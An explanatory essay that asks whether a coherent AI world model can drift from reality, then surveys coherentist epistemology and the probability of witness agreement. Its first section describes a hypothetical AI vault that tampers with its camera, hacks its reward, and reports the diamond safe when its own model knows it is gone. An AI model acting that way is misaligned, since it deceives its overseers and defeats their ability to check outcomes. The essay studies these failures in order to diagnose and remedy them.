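# Can a self-consistent learned world model drift away from the world its overseers care about?

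## What does it mean for a world model to be consistent but wrong about the world?

A world model is the part of a learned AI system that represents how its surroundings work and predicts what the system will observe. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose world is a real living room. A camera turns the room into pixels, and a neural network turns the pixels into motor commands. Inside the network is the equivalent of a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it, and this is the world model. Li and colleagues apply the term only to internal maps that match the room, at least approximately. To ask how world models fail, it is more useful to define the term loosely, so that a world model can be wrong in the way a street map can.

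The model's latent state is its internal description of a situation at a given moment, stored as numbers inside the network that nobody observes directly. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) requires this state to cover more than the current observation. For example, a chair that the vacuum passed a minute ago is out of view but still matters for steering. In Kim's notation, the system compresses its history $h_t$ of observations and actions up to time $t$ into a latent state $z_t = \phi(h_t)$. It learns $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, the probability of each possible next latent state given the present one and the action $a_t$.

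Developers commonly train such a model by prediction. They feed it recorded observations, compare its forecast of the next stretch with what the sensors recorded, adjust the network's parameters to shrink the error, and repeat this many times. Nobody has to tell the network where the chair is. The latent state takes whatever form lowers the prediction error, and the developers hope this leads to an accurate picture of the room.

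An overseer is the person or process that judges the system's behaviour and acts on that judgement. The owner of a robot vacuum can look at the living room. The overseers of a system that runs a power grid mostly have sensor readings and the system's own reports, but they care about whether the grid works, not about the readings or reports themselves. So a world model could be internally consistent and excellent at forecasting the readings, yet be wrong about what its overseers care about or not represent it at all.

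### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, describe an imaginary building that makes this possibility concrete. The SmartVault holds a diamond. It has a camera and a great many actuators, which in the right combination can stop even a sophisticated robbery, but the combinations are too complicated for people to work out. An AI therefore operates the vault, and it chooses its actions in stages:

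1. A learned predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show if the vault carried out that sequence.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good each outcome looks. A second model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search procedure goes through many candidate sequences and picks one whose predicted video should get a high rating.

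The arrangement is attractive because the people never need to understand the actions. This is also its weakness, because some action sequences produce a video that looks fine even though the diamond is gone. The vault might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. Or a screen showing a picture of the diamond might be placed in front of the camera, producing the same pixels as a safe diamond would.

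Putting up the screen is sensor tampering, which means changing what the sensors show instead of the state of affairs they are meant to show. Among the many ways to do this, Christiano and colleagues list replacing the camera's data and pointing a working camera at a moving picture. Tampering can also involve more than one sensor. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) defines the problem in terms of a system that manipulates several measurements at once to give the illusion of a good result. Nothing in the vault has to aim at deception. The predictor forecasts video, the search looks for actions that get high ratings, and putting up the screen is one of those actions.

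Christiano and colleagues think that in the central cases the predictor does "know" about the screen. They reason that if the model correctly predicted what the camera would show after it stopped showing the room, something in the model's computation must have tracked the tampering. They do not define knowledge formally, but one of the signs they offer is a feature of the model's internal computation that correlates robustly with the fact in question, where the correlation is part of the reason the model predicts well.

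This reasoning covers only tampering that the model had to foresee to predict the video correctly. If an outside thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake while the camera can't see, a model that assumes the original is still there will predict every frame correctly, and we have no reason to think it knows about the theft.

### Coherence and predictive fit

Coherence is how well a set of beliefs or outputs fit together. It covers several distinct properties. The vault's model is logically consistent if it never holds contradictory beliefs, such as that the diamond is on the pedestal and that the pedestal is empty. To obey the probability axioms, a model that assigns a 90% chance to the diamond being in the room must assign a 10% chance to it not being there. The model's beliefs support one another if each makes the others more likely, as with the beliefs that the door stayed shut, the alarm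 stayed silent and the diamond is where it was. The model shows self-agreement if it gives the same answer each time the overseers ask the same question. A model can have all of these properties and still be wrong about whether the diamond is there.

Predictive fit, unlike consistency, is how well the model predicts observations from outside it. Changing the model's beliefs doesn't change what the camera records next. If the model predicts a thief in the corridor at noon and the corridor stays empty, its error goes up, even if the thief was consistent with everything else in its latent state.

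A model trained on camera footage is therefore not a pure case of coherence, since the footage provides an outside check. The classic worries about coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by its fit with other beliefs, concern systems with no such check, so they apply to this model only to a limited extent.

The case would be different if the developers disconnected the camera and trained the predictor on videos that it generated itself. If those videos always show a diamond, each round of training can strengthen the model's prediction of a diamond, with no footage from the vault to correct it. This is much closer to training on coherence alone, because the only standard left inside the training loop is agreement with what the model already produces. It is still not quite coherence alone, since the model started with what it had learned from real footage and people may still select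 which of its videos to use.

Predictive fit has two limits of its own. First, it measures only outputs, and very different internal processes can produce the same outputs. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. Second, and more relevant to the diamond, Kim argues that a latent state can preserve everything needed to forecast observations while discarding distinctions that affect reward or the choice of action. If developers grade a predictor only on video, representing the difference between a diamond and a flawless fake won't improve its score unless that difference shows up in some frame, even though the owners care about little else.

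The owners want the camera to provide grounding, a link to the world that lets the facts correct a model's beliefs, whatever else the model predicts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how such a link can fail. An AI answers questions about the weather from one station's measurements, and the station's wind gauge jams at "no wind". A model that only had to forecast the gauge's readings could now predict "no wind" every time and never be wrong. In the paper's example, however, the AI is scored on the real weather, checked against a second station. A capable AI that learns of the jam will then stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is.

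Grounding thus always applies to a particular belief. The vault's camera grounds the model's beliefs about future footage in all circumstances, but it grounds beliefs about the diamond only while light from the pedestal reaches the lens.

### Three failures behind the same picture

Suppose the diamond is gone, but a screen hides the empty pedestal and the camera shows a diamond. The overseers ask the system whether the diamond is safe, and it answers yes. This could happen in three ways, each needing a different remedy.

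**The model's picture is false.** The latent state has the diamond on its pedestal when it isn't there, so the answer "yes" reports that state correctly but is wrong about the world. Friedl and colleagues handle such cases by writing down two causal models, one of how the environment works and one of how the agent thinks it works. They illustrate the gap with two football referees who rely on their linesmen to judge offside. One referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time but are wrong on this occasion. He reports what he believes and is mistaken, though nobody in his position could have done better. The other referee is convinced that his linesmen have taken bribes, although their calls are always correct. When they report that a goal was onside, he discounts the report and disallows the goal.

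The trusting referee needs more information, while the suspicious one has all he needs but has the wrong theory of where it comes from. Because his theory explains in advance every call that contradicts it, more calls from the same linesmen will not help him much. A video replay might, if he has no such theory about the replay. He is a human example of a detached model, which would be coherent but wrong about the world its overseers care about.

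The vault also needs better evidence, either from a sensor that works on a different physical principle or from training cases in which someone has gone in and checked. Cleverer questioning would not help, because the model does not contain a better answer.

**The model's objective is tied to a signal.** Here the latent state correctly represents the diamond as missing and the screen as in place. The vault put the screen there because the reward depends on the camera's image. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The two can diverge if the agent interferes with the information the reward function gets about the world, as the vault does with the screen. They can also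 diverge if the agent rewrites the reward function itself, which in the vault would mean editing the program that rates the videos.

Both are forms of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the score's designers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces it to the use of proxies for most training measures, such as passing tests as a proxy for working code, or a user's rating as a proxy for a helpful conversation. Reward hacking does not require tampering. If the vault's score counted the frames in which a diamond is visible, the AI could get full marks by pushing the real diamond right up against a camera that hasn't been tampered with, even if that left the diamond within easy reach of the door.

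Repairing this failure requires changing what earns reward or which actions the system can take. Better evidence about the diamond does not help, since the model already has the facts. A more accurate world model may even make things worse, because it helps the search find screens that work. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes roughly these two fixes for reward hacking in general. A flawed reward should be revised, while a loose environment needs bug fixes and added constraints, though the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

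**The report departs from what the model knows.** Again the latent state has the diamond missing. This time the fault lies in the answer, or more exactly in the reporter, the component trained to answer questions from the latent state. Its "yes" does not express what that state implies. Friedl and colleagues give a definition that pins the fault down. Let $Y$ be the fact in question, $M^A$ the agent's own model of its environment, and $o$ what the agent observes. An answer $y$ is honest if no other value is more probable by the agent's own lights:

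$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_{M^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}.$$

An answer is truthful if $Y$ has the value $y$. The trusting referee was honest but not truthful, and the vault's "yes" in this last case is neither. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) draws the same distinction in a form suited to testing. It measures accuracy by comparing a model's beliefs with the truth, and honesty by comparing its statements with its beliefs. A model can therefore become more accurate without becoming more honest. The remedy for a false report is training or inspection that makes the answers follow the latent state. New sensors could expose this particular lie, but the system would already contain the information they provided.

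The last two failures can easily occur together, as when a vault puts up the screen and then reports that the diamond is safe, but either can occur without the other. A system with an honest reporter might choose a plan that puts up the screen but say so when asked, and the overseers could then reject it. A predictor that plays no part in choosing actions might correctly forecast that a burglar will put up a screen, while its reporter fails to mention it.

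The wrong remedy can do harm. Extra cameras are a sensible response to a false picture, but if the AI earns its reward from the image, they start a contest between the overseers and their own security system, which Christiano and colleagues call dangerous and unstable. Yet the overseers see the same evidence in all three cases, a video of a diamond and the word "yes". To tell a mistaken model from a dishonest one, they need some independent view of what the model holds to be true. Interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal computation, sometimes provide one. When they do not, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined".

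## Why did philosophers doubt that coherence alone can justify beliefs about the world?

A predictor trained only on videos it generated is checked against almost nothing except its own output. Philosophers have long asked whether human beliefs could be justified in a similar way, by being checked only against one another. Coherentists hold that they could, and the usual modern argument for their view starts from a puzzle about reasons.

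If every belief needs another belief to justify it, nobody could ever finish justifying anything. *Coherence as a Test for Truth* (Stern, 2004) presents this puzzle as an exchange in which one person makes a claim and another asks how she knows. She answers with something else she believes, he asks what grounds she has for that, and he can keep asking for as long as she can answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Lucy, who is sure that she will pass tomorrow's exam because she did well in earlier exams and has prepared for this one. Those reasons are also beliefs, so she needs reasons for them too. She might cite her memory of the marks, but then she needs reasons to trust her memory.

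Foundationalists stop the regress of justification at basic beliefs, which need no support from other beliefs, but it is difficult to find enough of them. Self-evident truths, which the tradition of Descartes relied on, support very little of what people ordinarily believe. Reports of pure sensation either can be doubted or contain too little to justify many other beliefs. Reasoning in a circle is no better, because someone whose defence of a belief eventually relies on that same belief has given a doubter no reason to accept it.

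Laurence BonJour, in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), rejected the idea that justification runs in a chain. He argued that a whole system of beliefs is justified by its coherence, and that a single belief is justified only by belonging to such a system. Everyday justification still looks like a chain, because Lucy can stop once she reaches something that nobody in the conversation disputes. She has to answer that her beliefs support one another only when someone asks what justifies all of them at once. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that belonging to a coherent system can't be enough, because a belief can be the one member of a highly coherent system that doesn't fit.

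BonJour kept the usual definition of truth, on which a belief is true if it agrees with a reality independent of it. He therefore needed to argue that coherent beliefs are likely to agree with that reality, and most of the difficulties with his view came from that argument.

### What BonJour meant by coherence

BonJour gave five criteria:

1. A coherent system is logically consistent.
2. Its coherence rises with its probabilistic consistency. Believing something while also believing it to be extremely improbable breaks no law of logic, but it makes a system less coherent.
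3. Inferential connections between beliefs raise coherence, and they raise it further the more numerous and the stronger they are.
4. Coherence falls if the beliefs divide into groups with few such connections between them.
5. Unexplained anomalies in what the person believes lower coherence.

BonJour's notion of coherence combines logical consistency, probability and mutual support, but he says little about how to weigh them when one system has more connections and its rival has fewer anomalies. Even consistency alone is hard to check. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, quotes a calculation that an ideal computer, working through a truth table row by row, would need twenty billion years to check 138 independent propositions. This is a problem for BonJour, who wanted a person to be able to grasp the coherence of her own beliefs.

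All five criteria concern only what the person believes. Even an anomaly counts against a system of beliefs only if the person believes that it happened.

### Two separate objections

The encyclopedia illustrates mutual support with the beliefs that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum of money the next day. Normally, each belief is more likely to be true given the other two.

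According to the isolation objection, someone could hold these three beliefs, and many others that fit with them, even if John is innocent or no robbery took place. The beliefs would support one another just as well. Coherence is a relation among beliefs and does not require contact with what they are about. BonJour raised this objection to his own view in a passage that Hauptli quotes, writing that a system might count as justified while "utterly out of contact with the world that it purports to describe".

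The **alternative systems objection** uses a rival story in which James replaces John throughout. The new story is as coherent as the old one, but if there was only one robber, they can't both be true. If coherence were sufficient for justification, people who believed either story would be justified, so coherence could hardly be a sign of truth. However, negating every belief in a coherent system will not normally produce a coherent rival, since the denials need not explain or support anything.

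Answering the isolation objection doesn't necessarily answer the alternative systems objection, or vice versa, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the second as a variation on the first. If exactly one system were more coherent than all the rest, there would be no rivals to choose between, but one could still ask why that system should match the world. Conversely, input from the world might rule out most systems but leave two that fit it equally well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought this sometimes happens. Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, quotes him on "equally coherent but incompatible conceptual schemes which fit our experience equally well".

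### BonJour's defence

BonJour agreed that knowledge of the world needs input from the world. He tried to account for this input without treating any belief as credible independently of other beliefs, since that would have made him a foundationalist.

BonJour began by separating how a person comes to have a belief from what justifies it. He called beliefs that simply occur to people, without any inference, cognitively spontaneous. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, reports BonJour's example of a chemical test. Someone may infer in advance that a milky-white precipitate will form. When she looks into the test tube, she comes to believe something far more specific, that the precipitate is a certain shade of white and is settling in certain patterns and swirls. She would have trouble finding other beliefs from which she could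 have inferred all that.

The world causes a belief of this kind from outside the system, but on BonJour's account only other beliefs can justify it. For the belief that there is a red book on the desk, the justification runs as follows:

1. I have a cognitively spontaneous belief, of a visual kind, that there is a red book on the desk.
2. Conditions are normal: the light is good, and I am not under the influence of a hallucinogenic drug.
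3. Spontaneous beliefs of this kind, in these conditions, are very likely to be true.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

Each premise is supported by the rest of the system. The second rests on background knowledge, and the third is a generalisation about how reliable observers are. For the first, which concerns the person's own mind, BonJour appealed to introspection and to a presumption that people have a roughly correct grasp of what they believe. The same pattern explains why someone in a hall of mirrors should not trust her eyes. Her belief that she sees a fat man is just as spontaneous, but the second premise fails.

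This shows how a coherent system can include observation, but not that it must, so BonJour added the Observation Requirement. To be even a candidate for justification, a system of beliefs about the world "must contain laws attributing a high degree of reliability" to several kinds of cognitively spontaneous belief. This is BonJour's wording as quoted by the philosopher Susan Haack, who argues against it.

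With the requirement in place, BonJour could argue from coherence to truth. Observations arrive whether or not they fit a system of beliefs, and they can easily upset the coherence of a large one. In a passage reproduced in Hauptli's (2013) *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, he argued that if a system nevertheless stays coherent and stable over a long period, the best explanation is that its beliefs match reality closely enough for disruptive observations to be rare. This is a good argument if the observations are real. But it relies on something close to predictive fit, because the beliefs must survive a test from outside the system, and coherence alone does not supply such a test.

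His reply to the alternative systems objection also relied on observation. An arbitrary system might look coherent on paper, he said, but it would not stay coherent if somebody believed and applied it. If a man adopts an invented system in which the book on the desk is blue and his eyesight is reliable, he may look at the desk and find himself believing that the book is red. He then has to give up one of these beliefs, and he will have to make similar revisions every time he looks around.

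### Haack's dilemma

Haack (1992) argued in *Coherentism Discomposed* that the Observation Requirement has two meanings and that BonJour needed both. It could require a person to *believe* that she has cognitively spontaneous beliefs and that they are generally reliable, or it could require her to actually *have* such beliefs, prompted by her senses, and to believe them reliable.

Two people could have identical beliefs about a desk, including the belief that they learned all this by looking, when one of them did look and the other guessed and has forgotten guessing. If people can meet the requirement just by having beliefs about input, both of them meet it, so it doesn't guarantee any input. If the requirement is for real input, only the person who looked meets it. But then the two people differ in where their beliefs came from, not in how those beliefs relate to each other. A theory that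 makes justification depend on this difference is no longer coherentist.

Haack found that BonJour shifts from apparent input to real input. When he introduces the requirement, he writes that it secures "at least apparent input from the world". About thirty pages later, where his argument from coherence to truth depends on real input, he drops the words "at least apparent". The difference decides whether the argument works, because a system's long survival under real observation calls for an explanation, while survival under merely apparent observation may not. A system that supplies its own apparent input can supply input that suits it.

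Haack points out that one way BonJour might have argued from apparent input to real input is circular. He might have said that a person who is justified in believing that she makes observations probably does make them. But his reason for thinking that justified beliefs are probably true was the argument from long-run coherence, which depends on the input being real.

If BonJour's requirement is given the stronger reading, on which it demands real input, he loses more than the label "coherentism", because he would have had little reason to be a coherentist in the first place. He had rejected theories on which facts inaccessible to the believer can justify her beliefs, and the true origin of her beliefs may be such a fact. He had even remarked that if such facts were acceptable, the foundationalist theories that use them would be "far simpler and more plausible" than coherentist ones.

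BonJour (1997) gave up coherentism in *Haack on Justification and Experience*. He wrote that a carefully built coherentist theory can contain "a semblance of empirical input", but that nothing consistent with thoroughgoing coherentism can guarantee that it is more than a semblance. The alternative systems objection then returns in full. If a system only has to contain the belief that it receives observations, its inventor can combine that belief with any picture of the world.

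BonJour also explained why his appeal to actual use had failed. The man with the invented system was supposed to run into trouble when he looked at the desk and found himself believing that the book was red, because his system predicted that he would believe it was blue. But this requires him to know which belief occurred to him. If he is simply aware of it, then something other than coherence justifies that knowledge. If he has only a further belief about what occurred to him, then an invented system can also include a further belief that the expected blue-book belief occurred. The defence therefore relied on a kind of introspective awareness that a coherentist is not entitled to use.

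The concession leaves part of the 1985 argument intact. If a person's spontaneous beliefs come from the world, the long-run coherence of her system is still a good reason to think it roughly true. But BonJour failed to establish from inside the system that those beliefs do come from the world. He continued to think that the correct theory would have a large coherentist component, though Stern records that he later abandoned coherentism for foundationalism.

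### Where other philosophers put the link to the world

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, agreed that coherence cannot guarantee truth, but he tried to connect beliefs to the world without adding a new kind of reason. *Reasons for Belief* (Ginsborg, 2006) quotes his claim that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another ...". In his view, a sensation can cause a belief but cannot justify it.

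Davidson linked beliefs to the world through what makes them about one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes an interpreter who hears a speaker of an unknown language make the same sounds whenever a rabbit is present, and provisionally takes the sounds to be about rabbits. Davidson held that in the plainest cases the object of a belief *is* its cause, and that two people who respond to each other and to the same things around them fix what that object is. On this view, a person could not be wrong about nearly everything, because beliefs with no regular connection to rabbits would not be about rabbits. Belief, as Davidson put it, "is in its nature veridical". Coherence can then help justify a belief, because one that fits with a largely true body of beliefs is likely to be true itself.

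Davidson's answer to the isolation objection is serious but limited. Any single belief could still be false, and the answer depends on a causal history that nobody can discover by examining the beliefs alone. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to create an exact replica of him. The replica would behave just as he did, but he denied that it would have any thoughts, because it had never interacted with the world in the right way. Some of his supporting arguments held up less well. In one, he imagined an interpreter who knows everything and would have to find a speaker mostly right in order to understand them. As Brons relates, Davidson later dismissed this as a "sortie into science fiction" and regretted having called his view a coherence theory of truth.

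John McDowell thought that a merely causal link between experience and belief was too weak. If experience can prompt beliefs but never support them, he argued, thinking becomes "frictionless spinning in a void", and it is hard to see how beliefs could be about the world at all. Byrne (1996), in *Spin Control*, explains why the case of a brain in a vat made McDowell uneasy. Davidson's approach implies that the brain's beliefs are mostly true, because they are about its electronic surroundings. McDowell replied that this reassures us in the wrong way, because it makes us less sure what we believe instead of showing that we are in touch with the world we thought our beliefs were about. He proposed that experience already has conceptual content and so can itself be a reason for belief. If an object looks square, that is a reason to believe that it is square.

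Two replies to McDowell are useful, though neither settles the matter. Byrne suggests that a follower of Davidson could deny that the brain has experiences like ours, or that it has a mind to interpret. Ginsborg distinguishes two kinds of reason. The fact that a freezer has been left open is a reason to think the food will melt, but merely believing that it is open also makes it reasonable to expect melted food, whether or not the belief is true. She argues that Davidson was talking about reasons of this second, psychological kind, and that experiences as McDowell conceives them cannot serve as reasons of this kind. Her distinction also explains part of coherentism's appeal, since beliefs can make one another reasonable in the psychological sense even when they are false.

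Keith Lehrer, also a coherentist, held that a belief is justified if the believer can answer objections to it. If a woman accepts that she sees a tree, a critic might suggest that she is hallucinating, or that she couldn't tell if she were. She is justified if what she accepts, including about her own reliability, allows her to answer every such objection. On this account, her view of herself as a reliable judge links her beliefs to the world. The account captures what it is to hold a belief responsibly, but someone who is hallucinating and thinks herself reliable could give the same answers. Lehrer treated justification as only one component of knowledge.

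A less demanding repair is weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen beliefs which already have some credibility of their own but cannot create credibility from nothing. C. I. Lewis set it out in 1946. He compared beliefs to witnesses who independently tell the same story. None of them needs to be very trustworthy, but he thought their agreement would not help if their individual reports were worth nothing. He was right on the usual probabilistic reading of "independently". The link to the world is whatever gives a report from the senses or memory its initial credibility. Some earlier philosophers now classed as coherentists also started from such reports. On Stern's reading, F. H. Bradley used coherence to sort true from false among what perception and memory deliver. For example, someone glances out of the window and believes that it is raining, then looks again and decides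 that the drops were midges. She got both beliefs by looking, and coherence helps her choose between them.

Paul Thagard's theory shows why coherence needs a starting point of this kind. He treats coherence as a problem of dividing a set of propositions into those to accept and those to reject. Two propositions that fit together, such as a hypothesis and the evidence it explains, create a positive constraint, which a person satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Two that conflict create a negative constraint, which she satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. The best division satisfies the most constraints. But if she swaps the two sides of any division, accepting what she had rejected and rejecting what she had accepted, the same propositions are still grouped together. The swapped division therefore satisfies exactly the same constraints and, on these rules alone, is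 just as coherent as the original.

Thagard breaks the tie with a further principle, data priority. Reports of what someone has observed "have a degree of acceptability on their own". They can still be rejected if too much else counts against them, but they bias the solution towards one side. This makes his theory a form of weak foundationalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

Haack thinks such compromises are unstable. In *Reply to BonJour* (Haack 1997), she considers a view on which basic beliefs get some initial justification from experience alone and then gain more from other beliefs. She asks why those other beliefs should count later but not at the start. She argues that nobody could believe there is a dog in the room without any other beliefs about dogs or about their own ability to recognise one at that distance. BonJour was unpersuaded. He saw no clear case in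 which ordinary beliefs give a basic belief any support beyond what they got from other basic beliefs.

Haack models her alternative, foundherentism, on a crossword puzzle. A solver checks each entry against its clue, which corresponds to experience, and against the entries that cross it, which correspond to other beliefs. She needs both, and no entry has to go in first. How far a person is justified in a belief depends on how strongly her evidence favours it, how secure her other reasons are without help from that belief, and how much of the relevant evidence she has. Her evidence must include experience. For the belief that there is a rabbit on the lawn, it might include the fact that she is in the state a normal person would be in when looking at a rabbit three feet away in good light. She has to be in that state, but she doesn't have to believe that she is.

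So Haack places the link in the person's actual perceptual states, and she openly assumes that people normally perceive the things around them. If an evil demon were producing our experiences, she says, our standards of justification would break down, and no other standards would do better. BonJour found the general shape of her theory promising but objected that it assumes an answer to the hardest question without arguing for it. That question is how experience can justify a belief if it is only a cause, with no content that could bear logically on the belief. Haack answered that she was spelling out the standards people already use when they judge whether someone has good evidence. That is a fair description of her project, but it doesn't explain why those standards work.

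Despite their differences, weak foundationalism and foundherentism both require the link to exist in fact. Thagard's data must come from actual observations, and Haack's perceptual evidence must be true of the person. Believing that these conditions hold does not make them hold. The woman who pieced her desk together from guesswork believes that she saw it, and this belief fits with everything else she believes, just as it does for the woman who looked. A sign of input is evidence only if the sign would be less likely to appear without the input, and this belief appears in both cases. A system's own statement that it receives input is therefore no evidence that it does, unless there is some reason, from outside the beliefs in question, to think that the statement would stop if the input did.

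## When does agreement among beliefs make them more likely to be true?

C. I. Lewis thought that agreement among independent witnesses could turn weak evidence into strong evidence, as long as each report had some credibility on its own. He reasoned that false witnesses have many false stories to choose from, so several of them would be very unlikely to choose the same one by chance. BonJour, in his coherentist period, replied that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" as long as the witnesses are genuinely independent (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

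We can use probability theory to decide between them, but only after defining "independent" and "no credibility" precisely. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives an example. A crime has ten suspects, including Smith, each with a 10% chance of being the culprit. Witnesses come forward one after another, and all name Smith.

### Why worthless reports stay worthless

Let $A$ be the proposition that Smith did it, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the propositions that the first and second witnesses name him. The usual reading of "independent" is conditional independence:

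$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A), \qquad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A)$$

Once we know whether Smith did it, the first report doesn't help us predict the second. The reports can still be correlated. If the witnesses are at all reliable, hearing one of them name Smith makes his guilt more likely, and so makes it more likely that the next will name him too. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, explains that this correlation is harmless because it comes from the facts the witnesses are reporting. The condition excludes connections that come from elsewhere, as when one witness overhears another.

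The usual reading of "no credibility" is a condition called Nonfoundationalism, on which a single report makes no difference:

$$P(A \mid E_1) = P(A), \qquad P(A \mid E_2) = P(A)$$

BonJour's claim then becomes that two such reports can together raise the probability of $A$. The philosopher Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that they can't. The proof takes four steps:

1. By Bayes' theorem, $P(A \mid E_1) = P(E_1 \mid A)\,P(A)/P(E_1)$. Nonfoundationalism makes the left side equal to $P(A)$, so $P(E_1 \mid A) = P(E_1)$.
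2. $P(E_1)$ is a weighted average of $P(E_1 \mid A)$ and $P(E_1 \mid \neg A)$. Since it equals the first, it must equal the second as well. The witness is just as likely to name Smith if he is innocent as if he is guilty, and the same holds for the other witness.
3. Conditional independence lets us multiply, so $P(E_1, E_2 \mid A) = P(E_1)P(E_2)$. The result for $\neg A$ is the same, and therefore $P(E_1, E_2) = P(E_1)P(E_2)$ too.
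4. Applying Bayes' theorem again gives

$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = \frac{P(E_1)\,P(E_2)\,P(A)}{P(E_1)\,P(E_2)} = P(A).$$

Olsson extended the result to witnesses who report different things, for example one who says that a suspect owns a gun and another who says that he is a professional criminal. An example from *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) makes the theorem intuitive. Tim and Tam each toss a fair coin and, if it lands heads, report that a particular event happened. Both coins land heads, so both report the event, but their agreement is no evidence of whether it happened.

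### How much agreement is worth

For witnesses who are worth something, it is easiest to work with odds. Given conditional independence, each report multiplies the odds on $A$ by a fixed factor, which is how much likelier the report is if $A$ is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1, \dots, E_n)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1, \dots, E_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \times \cdots \times \frac{P(E_n \mid A)}{P(E_n \mid \neg A)}$$

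Smith starts at odds of 1 to 9. If each witness doubles the odds, two reports bring them to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31, and ten bring them to 1,024 to 9. The probability that Smith is guilty depends heavily on what kind of witnesses have named him:

| Witnesses | One report | Two reports | Ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each doubles the odds | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Independent, each raises the odds by a tenth | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
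| Independent and worthless | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One witness who doubles the odds, and perfect copies of him | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Independent, each halves the odds | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

Lewis was right that poor witnesses can add up to near certainty. A witness who doubles the odds is still probably wrong when he names Smith, but ten such witnesses who agree are enough. Lewis also wrote that nobody needs to know how credible the reports are initially, as long as they have some credibility. Olsson points out that this conflicts with Lewis's other remark, that less credible reports need more agreement. The other remark is correct. The ten witnesses in the second row agree as completely as those in the first, but the probability that it was Smith is only 0.22, and it would take 72 of them to reach 0.99. So we can't tell how probable a story is from its coherence alone.

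Copied reports add no evidence, because once the first witness has spoken, the others will say the same whether or not it is true. Even a small chance of copying can greatly weaken the evidence from agreement. Suppose that each witness, when reporting independently, names Smith 20% of the time if Smith is guilty and 10% of the time if he isn't, and that there is a 1% chance that all ten are repeating one man's statement. Ten independent witnesses would almost never all name Smith, even if he were guilty. When all ten do name him, copying is by far the likelier explanation, and the probability of his guilt is 0.18 instead of the 0.99 it would be if they were certain to be independent. The effect is smaller if witnesses name Smith more often. With rates of 80% and 40%, each independent report still doubles the odds of guilt, but the probability after all ten name him is about 0.76. BonJour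 required us to be "confident" that the reports are independent, but in the first case 99% confidence is nowhere near enough.

The last row of the table describes witnesses who are more likely to name Smith if he is innocent than if he is guilty, such as friends of the real culprit who want to frame him. The more of these witnesses name Smith, the more likely he is to be innocent.

### Measuring coherence

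The witnesses against Smith all say the same thing, but beliefs more often support one another without being identical, like the beliefs about John's whereabouts, his gun and his bank deposit. To find out whether coherence makes such beliefs more likely to be true, we need a way to measure it.

Lewis called a set of statements congruent if each is more probable given all the others. Olsson shows that this definition is too broad. In an imaginary town, all the students, and nobody else, like to party, and all the people in their eighties, and nobody else, watch birds. Very few people are both students and in their eighties. The claims that a murder suspect there is a student, likes to party, is in his eighties and watches birds are congruent, because each follows from one of the others. But the first two claims make the last two very unlikely.

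Two later measures give coherence a degree. The overlap measure, which David Glass and Olsson proposed independently in 2002, is the probability that both claims are true, divided by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, is the number of times likelier the claims are to be true together than they would be if they were unrelated:

$$C_{\text{overlap}}(A,B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A \vee B)}, \qquad C_{\text{Shogenji}}(A,B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

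If two witnesses both name Smith, the overlap is 1, the highest possible, and Shogenji's measure is 10. If both say only that it was Smith, Jones or Brown, the overlap is still 1 but Shogenji's measure drops to 3.3. If one says "Smith, Jones or Brown" and the other "Smith, Green or White", the overlap is 0.2 and Shogenji's measure is 1.1. Olsson suggests that overlap captures how far the reports agree and Shogenji's measure captures how striking their agreement is. Philosophers have proposed many other measures and have not settled on one.

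### What the impossibility theorems rule out

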